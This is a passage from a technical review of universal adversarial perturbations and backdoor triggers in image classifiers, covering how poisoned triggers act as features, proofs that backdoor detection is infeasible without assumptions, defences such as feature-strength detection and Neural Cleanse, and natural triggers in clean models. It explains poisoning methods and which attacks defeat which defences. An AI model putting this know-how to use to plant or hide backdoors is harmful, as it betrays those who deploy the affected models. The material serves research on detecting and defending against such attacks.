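Park and colleagues repeated the random-target relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with UAPs. They found that a network learns less about the target class from UAPs than from image-specific perturbations, even if UAPs look more like that class. The table gives accuracy on clean photographs.

| Data and budget | Trained on ordinary perturbations | Trained on UAPs |
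|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10, $\ell_2$ budget 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ budget 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

These are the best scores over a range of training settings, and chance is 10%. A UAP fails on some images, so Park and colleagues kept only the images where it succeeded and shrank the comparison dataset to match.

Leaked robust features alone could explain scores this low, so Park and colleagues repeated the $\ell_\infty$ experiment with fixed targets, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%, still well above chance. They also trained linear classifiers on the UAP dataset, using features from existing networks. Features from an adversarially trained network gave 22.3% accuracy, and features from three ordinary networks gave 26.4% to 36.9%. So some robust features do leak,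 but UAPs also contain non-robust features.

A further control concerns the visible parts. When Park and colleagues amplified a UAP, ordinary networks responded more strongly, but an adversarially trained network did not respond at any strength. The faint bird head is therefore unlikely to be a weak version of the features that a robust network uses to recognise birds. It seems to be a non-robust feature that people can nevertheless recognise, which fits the finding of Springer and colleagues that the two kinds of feature overlap. (UAPs computed against adversarially trained networks look different: as Mummadi (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, reports, they are plainly visible and show patterns of the target scene.)

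UAPs also transferred less well. Park and colleagues took perturbed images that had fooled the original ResNet-18 and tested them on another ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. For all ten target classes, UAPs produced the target class less often than ordinary perturbations. If transfer depends on features that networks share, UAPs contain fewer of those features.

The change from an ordinary perturbation to a universal one is gradual. The table shows accuracy on clean photographs after training on perturbations computed with base sets of different sizes.

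| Images in the base set ($K$) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Recognisable birds appeared only at around 64 images, by which point most of the useful information had gone. Having to share one budget among several images explains little of the loss, since ordinary perturbations with half the budget gave 76.6%, far more than the 57.1% for pairs of images at the full budget. Variety among the images also explains little. Base sets drawn from a single broad class gave 23.9%, and those drawn from one of the original ImageNet classes, such as one breed of dog, gave 27.1%.

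The arithmetic of the search suggests how a pattern can look more like its class and still carry less information about it. Near the start, PGD follows the average gradient over the base set, which splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(\theta, x_i, t) = \bar g + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e_i.$$

Here $\bar g$ is the part that all images share and $e_i$ is the part specific to image $i$. If the $e_i$ are unrelated to one another, their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, leaving a cleaner pattern that is easier to recognise. But averaging also removes useful information, because the attack can use different cues in different images. Training on thousands of ordinary perturbations exposes a network to many of these cues, but training on UAPs exposes it to much the same bird head each time, and a detector for that one head recognises few real birds.

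Other observations support this account. When Park and colleagues searched repeatedly for UAPs with the same target, they found similar-looking ones, and adding a penalty to force variety mostly rearranged the same parts. They obtained distinct patterns, such as an ostrich's neck and the outline of a chicken, only when they trained a network on the finer classes and targeted each kind of bird separately. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had called their UAPs diverse because the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, but two copies of the same bird head in different places would also score low on that measure. Averaging does not explain everything. Accuracy drops sharply between one image and two, then hardly changes up to eight. Park and colleagues suspect that a shared perturbation has to interact with different non-robust features in each image.

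### The image as noise

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compared how much an image and a perturbation each contribute to a network's *logits*, the scores for each class before the network turns them into probabilities. They fed the network an image $x$, a perturbation $v$ and the sum $x + v$ separately, then calculated how strongly the logits for the sum, $z_{x+v}$, correlated with those for the image, $z_x$, and the perturbation, $z_v$. The input with the higher correlation contributes more to the combined result. To check the measure, they took 1,000 pairs of photographs and added the two photographs in each pair together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those pairs that photograph had the higher correlation.

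With a UAP aimed at "sea lion" on the network VGG-19, the logits for the image plus the UAP followed those of the UAP alone and had almost no correlation with those of the image alone. An untargeted UAP also dominated the image, but less strongly. When Zhang and colleagues instead added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1), the correlation with the image's logits was still 0.91. They concluded that a UAP contains the dominant features and that images "behave like noise" to it.

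With ordinary perturbations, by contrast, the combined logits still resembled those of the image more than those of the perturbation, even though the network now misclassified the image. On its own, an ordinary perturbation acted like noise, and it produced features of the target class only when combined with the image it was made for.

Zhang and colleagues based these comparisons mainly on one photograph and one target class. They also tested the prediction that, if images are only a background, it should matter little which images the attacker uses to compute a UAP. They computed UAPs for eight target classes against GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. UAPs computed from ImageNet photographs sent 59.9% of test images to the target class on average, and those computed from three other photograph collections sent 58.9% to 60.0%. Plain white images and random noise worked less well,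 so the background must at least resemble natural photographs.

Both studies found that a UAP's effect doesn't depend on any particular image, while an ordinary perturbation's effect depends on the image it was made for. Both also found that targeted UAPs transfer poorly between networks. Zhang and colleagues' sea-lion UAPs changed 35% to 60% of predictions on networks from other families, but got fewer than 2% of the images classified as sea lions. Targeted transfer was much higher only between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, with success rates of 14% in one direction and 45% in the other.

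The two studies define "feature" differently, which affects how UAPs compare with backdoor triggers. Zhang and colleagues count anything that shapes a network's logits as a feature. By that standard a UAP is much like a trigger, and dominance alone cannot distinguish them, because a white square that makes a network classify birds as trucks also has to override the image. Park and colleagues require a feature to help classify clean photographs. In the relabelling experiment, networks trained on UAPs scored 19% to 27%, whereas a network trained on an arbitrary mark for each class would have scored about 10%. By this measure a UAP contains evidence about its class, but it is closer to an arbitrary trigger than to a set of ordinary perturbations.

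### Universal perturbations without a target class

An untargeted UAP need not resemble any class. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku, 2019) made UAPs by adjusting only the frequency of a noise pattern, without access to the model's weights, outputs or training data. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) attributes the success of UAPs to networks' high sensitivity to high-frequency content, meaning fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a UAP that disrupts the internal features of several large networks for tissue images without aiming at a class, and attributes its effect to its structure, not just its strength.

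### Newer architectures

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and this affects what the perturbations look like. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) trained small networks to tell a vertical stripe from a horizontal one. Perturbations against a convolutional network repeated the stripe all over the image. The perturbation against a fully connected network, which has separate weights for each position, was mainly a single stripe in the centre, where the stripes in the training images were.

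Benz and colleagues also computed untargeted UAPs for vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, two designs that divide an image into square patches. When the attacker had access to the network's weights, the attack succeeded on 85% to 99% of images across all the architectures. The UAPs for vision transformers and MLP-Mixers had a tile pattern caused by the division into patches, so part of a UAP's content comes from the network's design rather than the data.

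UAPs transferred very unevenly between architectures. Those from convolutional networks had success rates of 12% to 14% on vision transformers, which misclassified 9% to 11% of the same images with no perturbation. UAPs from vision transformers had success rates of 21% to 46% on convolutional networks. MLP-Mixers misclassified at least 95% of images whichever network the UAP came from. Benz and colleagues have no clear explanation. Since the source made so little difference, the Mixers were probably not responding to class features shared with the source networks.

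More recent work shows that targeted UAPs can transfer well if the attacker computes them against many networks at once. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give matching images and captions similar outputs. A CLIP model classifies an image by finding the class description that fits it best. The paper tested UAPs with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 12/255 on nine encoders that were not used to compute them. An untargeted UAP computed against one encoder cut accuracy by 48% of its original value, averaged over eight datasets. Drawing on 64 encoders raised the cut to 76%. Targeted UAPs made with the same 64 encoders caused the test encoders to match 80% of images with a text that the attacker had chosen. A UAP that fools many networks must rely on what they have in common, so the poor targeted transfer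 reported in 2020 was partly a result of using one network at a time.

Even the untargeted UAPs for CLIP contained visible structures, which became clearer as the number of encoders and the success rate rose. Many looked to people like buildings with scraps of text, but the encoders matched them with unrelated concepts, including cheese. What a person sees in a UAP is therefore weak evidence of what a network responds to, which is a reason for caution about the bird heads too. The patterns appear to come from the encoders' training data. UAPs for encoders trained on remote-sensing images looked like such images, whereas changing the photographs used in the search had little effect.

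A universal perturbation's effect can depend on the image's content. *Semantic Router* (2025) presents a single perturbation for multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, that sends images with different meanings to different targets. This could not happen if the model ignored what the image showed. Zhang and colleagues' idea that the image acts only as noise therefore fits UAPs that push every image towards one class, but not this perturbation.

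## Backdoor triggers as features added to the training data

Under the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, a white square becomes a useful feature once an attacker adds it to some training images and labels them all "truck". But it is useful only in the poisoned data, and a defender who has only that data may be unable to tell it from a natural feature.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes. An attacker adds a trigger to a random 1% of the images and relabels all of them as class $t$. Class $t$ now has 10.9% of the labels, 9.9% from untouched images and 1% from triggered ones. Let $T$ be 1 for images with the trigger and 0 for the rest, and let $Y$ be 1 for images labelled $t$ and 0 for the rest. The correlation between them is

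$$\frac{P(T{=}1, Y{=}1) - P(T{=}1)\,P(Y{=}1)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}} = \frac{0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.109}{\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.109 \times 0.891}} \approx 0.29.$$

(The formula of Ilyas and colleagues scales the feature but not the label, and gives 0.18.)

The correlation is only 0.29, even though every triggered image has the label $t$, because the trigger is rare and most images labelled $t$ do not have it. If the trigger were on 0.1% of the images, the correlation would be only 0.09, but the trigger would predict $t$ just as reliably. Learning the trigger still lowers the training loss, because in nine out of ten triggered images the other features indicate another class.

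Whether the trigger is also a *robust* feature depends on how much it changes the pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and an adversary can change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. Suppose also that the trigger is a white patch with brightness 1, and that the same corner has an average brightness below 0.8 in every clean image. A feature that tests whether the corner's average brightness is above 0.9 then keeps its value under any allowed change, because the adversary can darken the patch only to about 0.97 and brighten a clean corner only to about 0.83. The correlation stays at 0.29 under attack, so the patch is a robust feature of the poisoned data.

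Now suppose the trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 0.02. The budget is large enough to subtract the pattern from every image that has it and to add it to every image of the other classes. The worst-case value falls from 0.29 to about −3.1, so the faint pattern is a non-robust feature. The value can go below −1 because the feature keeps its original scaling, in which a rare trigger counts for ten standard deviations. Some backdoor triggers are therefore robust features and others are non-robust, and this difference matters for what adversarial training does to them.

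### Why the trigger predicts nothing on clean data

If someone put the same trigger on a random 1% of the images and left the labels alone, 10% of the triggered images would belong to class $t$, as in the rest of the data, so the trigger would have no correlation with the label. A natural non-robust feature does correlate with the label in unaltered photographs, so it helps to classify them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) attributes this difference to sampling, describing a trigger as an extra feature that correlates with the label in a distorted sample but not in the true distribution.

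Some definitions of a backdoor require that the trigger have little or no effect on a clean model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the usual pixel-pattern backdoor as one where a clean model gives the same, correct answer with and without the pattern. Wang and Zhao allow the trigger to raise the share of images that a clean model assigns to class $t$ by a small margin, such as 0.1.

If clean data contain no evidence about whether the trigger predicts a label, an attacker can add poisoned examples that teach the model that it does. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows this for a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. Suppose all clean inputs lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space, and the trigger $\eta$ is perpendicular to that subspace. Clean inputs then have no component along $\eta$, so the weight in that direction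 doesn't affect the classifier's predictions on them. The poisoned examples alone determine that weight, and they can make $w \cdot \eta$ large enough to outweigh the contribution from the rest of the input.

The attacker does not need to know which directions are empty. When the input space has enough spare dimensions, a random direction works with high probability. Manoj and Blum also prove that the number of poisoned examples the attack needs does not grow with the clean dataset, so the poisoned share of the data can shrink towards zero. This fits the result of Chen and colleagues, who needed about 50 images in 600,000. Manoj and Blum measure the room for a backdoor by a learning problem's *memorization capacity*, which is the number of separate sets of inputs outside the clean data that a learner can label in any way while still labelling the clean data correctly. Some learning problems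 have a capacity of zero, and the attack can't succeed on them.

Photographs probably vary along most directions, but only very slightly along some. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied the model of two Gaussian classes that Ilyas and colleagues used for non-robust features. If the data vary independently along a direction with variance $s$, and the class mean has a component $\mu_v$ along it, the best clean classifier gives the direction a weight of $\mu_v/s$. This weight can be large for a non-robust feature. An arbitrary trigger, such as a corner patch, has a $\mu_v$ of about zero because it isn't designed to line up with the difference between the two classes. A clean model therefore gives it a weight close to zero, however small $s$ is. Poisoning changes this by giving the class mean a component along the trigger's direction.

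Flynn and colleagues proved that, for a classifier trained with squared loss, a trigger of a given strength works best along the direction in which the data vary least. In their experiments with a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes, triggers also worked best along low-variance directions. Triggers and non-robust features are thus most effective along similar directions, but the classes already differ along a non-robust feature in the clean data, whereas the attacker has to add that difference with a trigger.

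### What a defender can see

To check that difference, a defender needs to know what the clean data look like. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. Earlier defences mostly treated poisoned images as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. The theory behind it assumes that the data follow a known kind of distribution, such as a Gaussian, but nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.

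Khaddaj and colleagues give two demonstrations on ImageNet. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto varying numbers of cat photographs in the training set and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then pushed the trained model's prediction towards "cat". The altered images were fairly realistic and every label was correct, so it is hard to say why a detector should have flagged them. In the other, they left the training set unchanged, and adding a small tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make an ordinary model predict "tennis ball".

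The hat is the better example. Manoj and Blum require that a trigger leave the true label unchanged, and a photograph with a tennis ball added does contain a tennis ball. The antlers that Khaddaj and colleagues also mention, which make CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer" for other animals, avoid this objection. (Nobody planted that association, so in the terms used here antlers are a natural trigger.)

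*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) supports this with a formal result about a detector that has the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, and only has to decide whether anyone has poisoned the set. For the detector to work for every clean distribution and every attack, the size of the training set has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of possible inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are $256^{3072}$ possible images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while the required number is about 3,700 digits long.

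The bound vanishes if poisoned examples could never occur in clean data, but a defender usually can't assume that, as the hats show. A larger collection of known clean samples doesn't help either, because the bound doesn't depend on their number. Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can still work against particular kinds of attack. They conclude that every detector depends on some assumption about the attacker, whether or not its designers state it.

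Both arguments concern poisoned data, but an attacker who controls the training may leave no trace in the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that a malicious trainer can install by manipulating only the randomness of the training algorithm. Using these backdoors requires a secret key, whereas anyone can look for ordinary adversarial perturbations.

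### The assumptions behind existing defences

Khaddaj and colleagues sort defences by what they assume.

| Assumption | What the defence does | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images form separate groups in a network's internal representations | Removes the outliers | Poison designed to blend in with clean images |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as being small | Looks for patterns of that form | Other triggers, such as the hat |
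| Training on poisoned images does not improve accuracy on clean ones | Looks for groups of images that do not help with the rest | Some clean-label attacks |
| Common features are enough to classify clean data well | Trains models on separate parts of the data and combines them, so that a few poisoned images cannot change the answer | Data in which accuracy depends on rare features |

Later comparisons show that a defence's success depends heavily on whether the attack fits its assumption. In *RPP* (2026), activation clustering, a defence of the first kind, found 97.8% of images poisoned with a patch but only 23.1% of those poisoned with a warp. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, it found 9.3% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 26.7% of the clean ones. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that 20 images with a faint trigger were enough to defeat detectors that rely on poisoned and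 clean images being separable. *SCR* (2026), a newer work, openly states its detector's assumption that the defender has a small set of labelled images known to be clean.

### Feature strength

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the training set. For this purpose a feature $\phi$ is a yes-or-no property of an image, such as having cat ears or a red square. Its *support* $\Phi(S)$ is the set of images in the training set $S$ that have it. To measure how fast a model learns the feature, they train many models on random subsets $S'$ of the data and define the output function

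$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \in \Phi(S)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z; S') \;\big|\; |\Phi(S')| = k,\; z \notin S'\big]\Big].$$

Here $f(z; S')$ is the margin on image $z$ of a model trained on $S'$, meaning the logit of the label that $z$ has in the dataset minus the highest other logit. So $g_\phi(k)$ is the average margin on images with the feature after training on exactly $k$ other images that have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

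$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

Features differ in how much one more training example containing them changes a model. Another photograph of a rare dog breed improves accuracy on that breed a good deal, but another patch of sky changes little. To measure this effect for a trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10, relabelled those images as a single class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The margin on triggered images rose steadily with the number of triggered images in the training half, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

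The formal assumption is that the trigger has a greater strength than any other feature with the same number of supporting images, $p$. Khaddaj and colleagues justify it by what a backdoor has to achieve. Without poisoned images, the model should not respond to the trigger, so $g(0)$ is low. With all $p$ of them it should respond reliably, so $g(p)$ is high. The strengths along the way add up to the difference:

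$$\sum_{k=0}^{p-1} s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(p) - g_\phi(0).$$

An effective trigger must therefore be strong at some $k$, but not necessarily at the $k$ the method uses. The method measures strength only when $k$ is the number of triggered images in a typical random subset.

### From strength to a detector

A defender who knew the trigger could compute its strength directly. To search for an unknown trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues use *datamodels*, which predict the result of training from which images are in the training set. For each image $z$, they fit a weight $w_z[i]$ for every training image $i$, so that the weights of the images in a training set $S'$ add up to approximately the margin on $z$ after training on $S'$. Each weight $w_z[i]$ estimates how much image $i$ affects the margin on $z$.

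With subsets of a fixed size, including one more image with the feature means leaving out one without it. The strength of a feature is therefore approximately

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in \Phi(S)}\left(\operatorname*{mean}_{i \in \Phi(S)} w_z[i] \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \notin \Phi(S)} w_z[i]\right),$$

which is large when the images in the set affect one another much more than other images affect them. If the trigger is the strongest feature and the datamodels are accurate enough, the set of $p$ images with the highest value is exactly the set of triggered images.

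Finding that set exactly is computationally infeasible, and the defender does not know $p$, so Khaddaj and colleagues try ten sizes from 10 to 5,120 images. For each size, they start from 1,000 random sets and swap images in and out as long as the value improves. Images that appear often in the resulting sets get a high score, and the defence deletes the 10% of the training set with the highest scores.

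### Results on CIFAR-10

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this in eight settings and trained 100,000 small networks for each. Two of the attacks, marked "perturbed" in the table, used Turner and colleagues' clean-label method. The table gives two results as AUROC, the probability (in percent) that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one, so 50 is chance. For the first, Khaddaj and colleagues used the true list of poisoned images to estimate the trigger's strength at every training image. The second uses the detector's own scores, which are computed without that list.

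| Attack | Poison rate | AUROC, true list known | AUROC, detector | Accuracy on triggered images, before and after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, trigger A | 1.5% | 99.9 | 94.3 | 19.9% → 85.1% |
| Dirty-label, trigger A | 5% | 60.9 | 92.3 (smaller subsets) | 12.9% → 83.1% |
| Dirty-label, trigger B | 1.5% | 98.0 | 74.4 | 49.6% → 84.1% |
| Dirty-label, trigger B | 5% | 97.7 | 80.2 | 10.7% → 83.7% |
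| Clean-label, perturbed | 1.5% | 99.9 | 93.4 | 75.6% → 83.7% |
| Clean-label, perturbed | 5% | 99.9 | 93.2 | 41.9% → 84.8% |
| Clean-label, plain | 5% | 97.0 | 91.1 | 71.7% → 84.0% |
| Clean-label, plain | 10% | 98.3 | 95.5 | 52.1% → 84.7% |

After cleaning, the models were nearly as accurate on triggered images as on clean ones, and the attack success rate was below 4% in every setting. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points, because most of the deleted images were harmless. The attack success rate was 1.2% even in the setting where the detector's AUROC was 74.4, so the defence doesn't have to find every poisoned image.

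Inverse Self-Paced Learning, a rival defence based on the third assumption in the earlier table, did about as well as the new method against the dirty-label attacks. In the last setting, it left the attack success rate at 26%, while the new method reduced it to 3%. Contrary to the assumption behind that defence, plain clean-label images can help a model with clean images, because they are ordinary members of their class with a mark on them.

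The one low AUROC, 60.9, came from a backdoor with so many triggered images that models trained on a random half of the data had already learned the trigger fully. One more example made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was essentially zero, although the attack worked on 96% of images. When Khaddaj and colleagues used random subsets of 30% instead, the AUROC rose to 99.3. They noticed the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned. A real defender would not know this and would have to try several subset sizes.

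The high figures in the same column also support the assumption only indirectly. They show that the trigger affects triggered images more than clean ones, but don't compare the trigger with other features. The detector's scores are a fairer test, since the search has to pick out the triggered images from among all other sets. Those scores are lower in every setting that used random halves.

### Weak triggers and strong natural features

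Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if a trigger is not the strongest feature, some natural feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one. The saturated backdoor shows a gap in this argument, because a trigger can be very effective and still have almost no strength at the point where the method measures it.

*Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) found that many other detectors also become unreliable when poison rates are low or triggers are faint, and that detection generally improves as the backdoor gets stronger. Its method strengthens the backdoor by training a model with sharpness-aware minimisation before looking for the poisoned samples. Crawford and colleagues had used the same training method to reduce adversarial bugs, which are flaws of single networks.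 If it weakens these bugs but strengthens backdoors, that is slight evidence that networks learn a trigger in much the same way as a natural feature.

An attacker can't always get a stronger backdoor by making the trigger more visible. *SoK* (2023) found that the size of a patch affects the attack success rate more than the poison rate does. Flynn and colleagues, however, held the trigger used at test time fixed and varied only its strength $\alpha$ in the training images. In their model, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger direction follows

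$$\frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive and do not depend on $\alpha$. The weight rises, peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls, because a very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight is enough. The attack success rate of a ResNet-18 with a patch of two by two pixels peaked in the same way. How conspicuous a trigger looks in the training data is therefore a poor guide to its strength as a feature.

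Natural features can also be strong. Many ImageNet photographs have Chinese watermarks, which earlier work had found push networks towards "carton". In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) put random strings of characters on 998 ImageNet photographs and tested 20 widely used networks. They found that Chinese watermarks also push networks towards "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", and affect as many as 285 of GoogLeNet's 1,000 outputs. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected real photographs of bird feeders without birds, which ImageNet models consistently classify as hummingbirds.

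These cases blur the contrast between natural and poisoned data. A watermark has no more to do with cartons than a white square does with trucks. The association comes from how people gathered the photographs, but it is a real regularity within ImageNet. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls such weaknesses "natural vulnerabilities" rather than "trojans", because "trojan" implies intent. A detector that looks for strong features can't measure intent, because intent is not a property of the images.

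This hardly matters to a defender who wants to remove anything an attacker could exploit, and deleting watermarked images of cartons may even be an improvement. It matters more if the defender wants to know whether somebody tampered with the data. The method may also delete images worth keeping. Khaddaj and colleagues explain strength using the example of a rare dog breed, which is itself a strong feature with few supporting images. Their experiments all used CIFAR-10, so they do not show how often this would happen on a dataset like ImageNet, which has many rare subgroups and known watermarks.

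Finding the poisoned training images is easier for a defender who has caught the trigger in use. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) starts from a triggered test image and looks for the training images responsible for the model's prediction. On CIFAR-10, with a different small patch for each class and 50 poisoned images per class, the method recovered the poisoned images almost perfectly. It does not have to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature, because the test image already contains the trigger.

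## Triggers found in clean models, and how to tell them from implanted ones

Users who download a trained model rarely have its training data, so they usually can't search the data for poisoned images. They can instead search the model for a trigger. In this method, called *trigger inversion*, they look for a small pattern for each class that makes the model assign most images to that class. But such patterns also exist in models that nobody has tampered with, so finding one doesn't prove that someone implanted a backdoor.

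### Neural Cleanse

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) gave trigger inversion its standard form. They reasoned that if a model has a backdoor with target class $t$, adding the trigger to any image makes the model classify it as $t$. The smallest change that moves every image to $t$ therefore can't be larger than the trigger, which attackers keep small. The other classes have no trigger, so moving every image to one of them should take a much larger change.

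A candidate trigger has two parts, a pattern $\Delta$ the size of the image and a mask $m$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, which sets how far the pattern replaces the image there:

$$G(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a given class $t$, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L(\theta, G(x), t)\right] + \lambda \|m\|_1 .$$

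The first term pushes clean images toward class $t$. The second penalizes the sum of the mask values, which keeps the trigger small. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the images were classified as $t$. They repeated the search for every class and got one trigger size for each.

They then looked for outliers among the trigger sizes by calculating how far each size lies from the median. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD), and 1.4826 times the MAD estimates the standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. The *anomaly index* of a class is the distance of its trigger size from the median, divided by that estimate. A class counts as infected if its trigger is small and its index is above 2.

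Suppose the triggers for nine of ten classes have sizes 48, 50, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55, 56 and 58, and the tenth has size 9. The median is 52.5, the MAD is 2.5, and the index of the tenth class is $43.5 / (1.4826 \times 2.5) \approx 11.7$. If the tenth trigger had size 44, the median and the MAD would stay the same and the index would be 2.3, still above the threshold. When the other classes lie close together, a trigger only a little smaller than theirs is enough to put the index above the threshold.

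Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognize digits, traffic signs or faces, along with their clean counterparts. The backdoored models all had an index above 3, and the clean ones were all below 2. In the four models with a plain white square as the trigger, the recovered pattern appeared in the right place but was often smaller than the trigger. In one, the planted square covered 576 pixels, while the values in the recovered mask added up to 171. The other two models had triggers that the attacker had designed to excite particular neurons. In those, the recovered pattern activated the same neurons, but it appeared elsewhere in the image, looked different and was less than a sixth of the trigger's size. Trigger inversion finds a pattern that the model responds to, but it may not be the attacker's.

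The method also flagged uninfected classes, including 23 in a model that recognises 1,283 faces. Chance could explain that number, since about 2% of normally distributed values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be 29 faces. However, the method flagged no classes in the clean version of the same model. Wang and colleagues did not regard the alarms on uninfected classes as a problem, because those classes were easier to attack than the rest.

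### The same search as for a universal perturbation

Neural Cleanse solves nearly the same problem as a search for a targeted UAP. It replaces pixels, whereas a UAP usually adds to them, and it penalises the size of the mask, whereas a UAP search caps the size of the change. Its objective is the same whether or not anyone tampered with the model. Wang and colleagues distinguished backdoors from adversarial attacks by arguing that an adversarial change works only on the image it was made for, but this isn't true of universal perturbations.

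Later tests confirmed that triggers found in clean models overlap with implanted ones. *Neural Cleanse* can return a pattern that sends almost every input to a class nobody poisoned, which *Pick your Poison* (2023) attributes to universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs). On CIFAR-10, the recovered "trigger" for the airplane class looked like an airplane. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that *Neural Cleanse*'s anomaly index threshold of 2 sometimes produces very high false positive rates.

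Small natural patterns can also make a backdoor hard to detect. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) searches each pair of classes for a trigger that changes the model's prediction from one class to the other. It calls such a pattern an "intrinsic backdoor pattern" when both classes are clean. When the planted trigger was a warp, the triggers found were small for both clean and backdoored pairs, so their size could not be used to tell the pairs apart.

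The largest body of evidence on false alarms comes from TrojAI, a competition in which the US intelligence research agency IARPA gave teams a mixture of clean and backdoored models to sort. In the second round, the models classified synthetic traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. In one clean model, two of the classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. Adding a patch that resembled one sign's symbol to the other sign was enough to make the model confuse the second sign with the first.

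The planted triggers in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner had to allow for large patterns to catch them all. Liu and colleagues used a scanner called ABS, which examines individual neurons to narrow down the possible target classes before it searches for a trigger. With the trigger size limit set to 3,200 pixels, ABS raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean models. Neural Cleanse flagged 180 of 252 backdoored models (71%) and 332 of the 552 clean ones (60%), so an alarm from it was only weak evidence of a backdoor.

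### Natural triggers in downloaded models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched clean models for natural triggers. For each of eleven kinds of planted image trigger from earlier attacks, they looked for a natural trigger of the same form that was no larger than the planted one. The models came from public collections: 20 trained on ImageNet, 20 on CIFAR-10, 14 for text and two for program code. They found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural triggers in these models, and the best existing scanner found 65, all of them patches. The 2024 published version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* by Tao, Cheng and colleagues, leaves out the two code models and adds experiments on what causes natural triggers.

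A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9% of the image, made a VGG-16 network from the official PyTorch website classify 93.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as the target class. Tao and colleagues compared it with a planted patch that covered 4.6% of the image. The table gives their results for some of the other forms on the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

| Form of trigger | Average success rate | Range over models |
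|---|---|---|
| Half of another image | 99.95% | 99.9–100% |
| Patch | 88.3% | 75.9–95.5% |
| Blended pattern | 86.4% | 61.3–99.9% |
| Simulated reflection | 79.7% | 60.5–91.9% |
| Faint stripes | 68.7% | 39.3–86.3% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% | 29.5–94.4% |
| Pattern that changes with the image | 57.7% | 37.5–82.1% |
| Warp | 31.5% | 18.9–46.4% |

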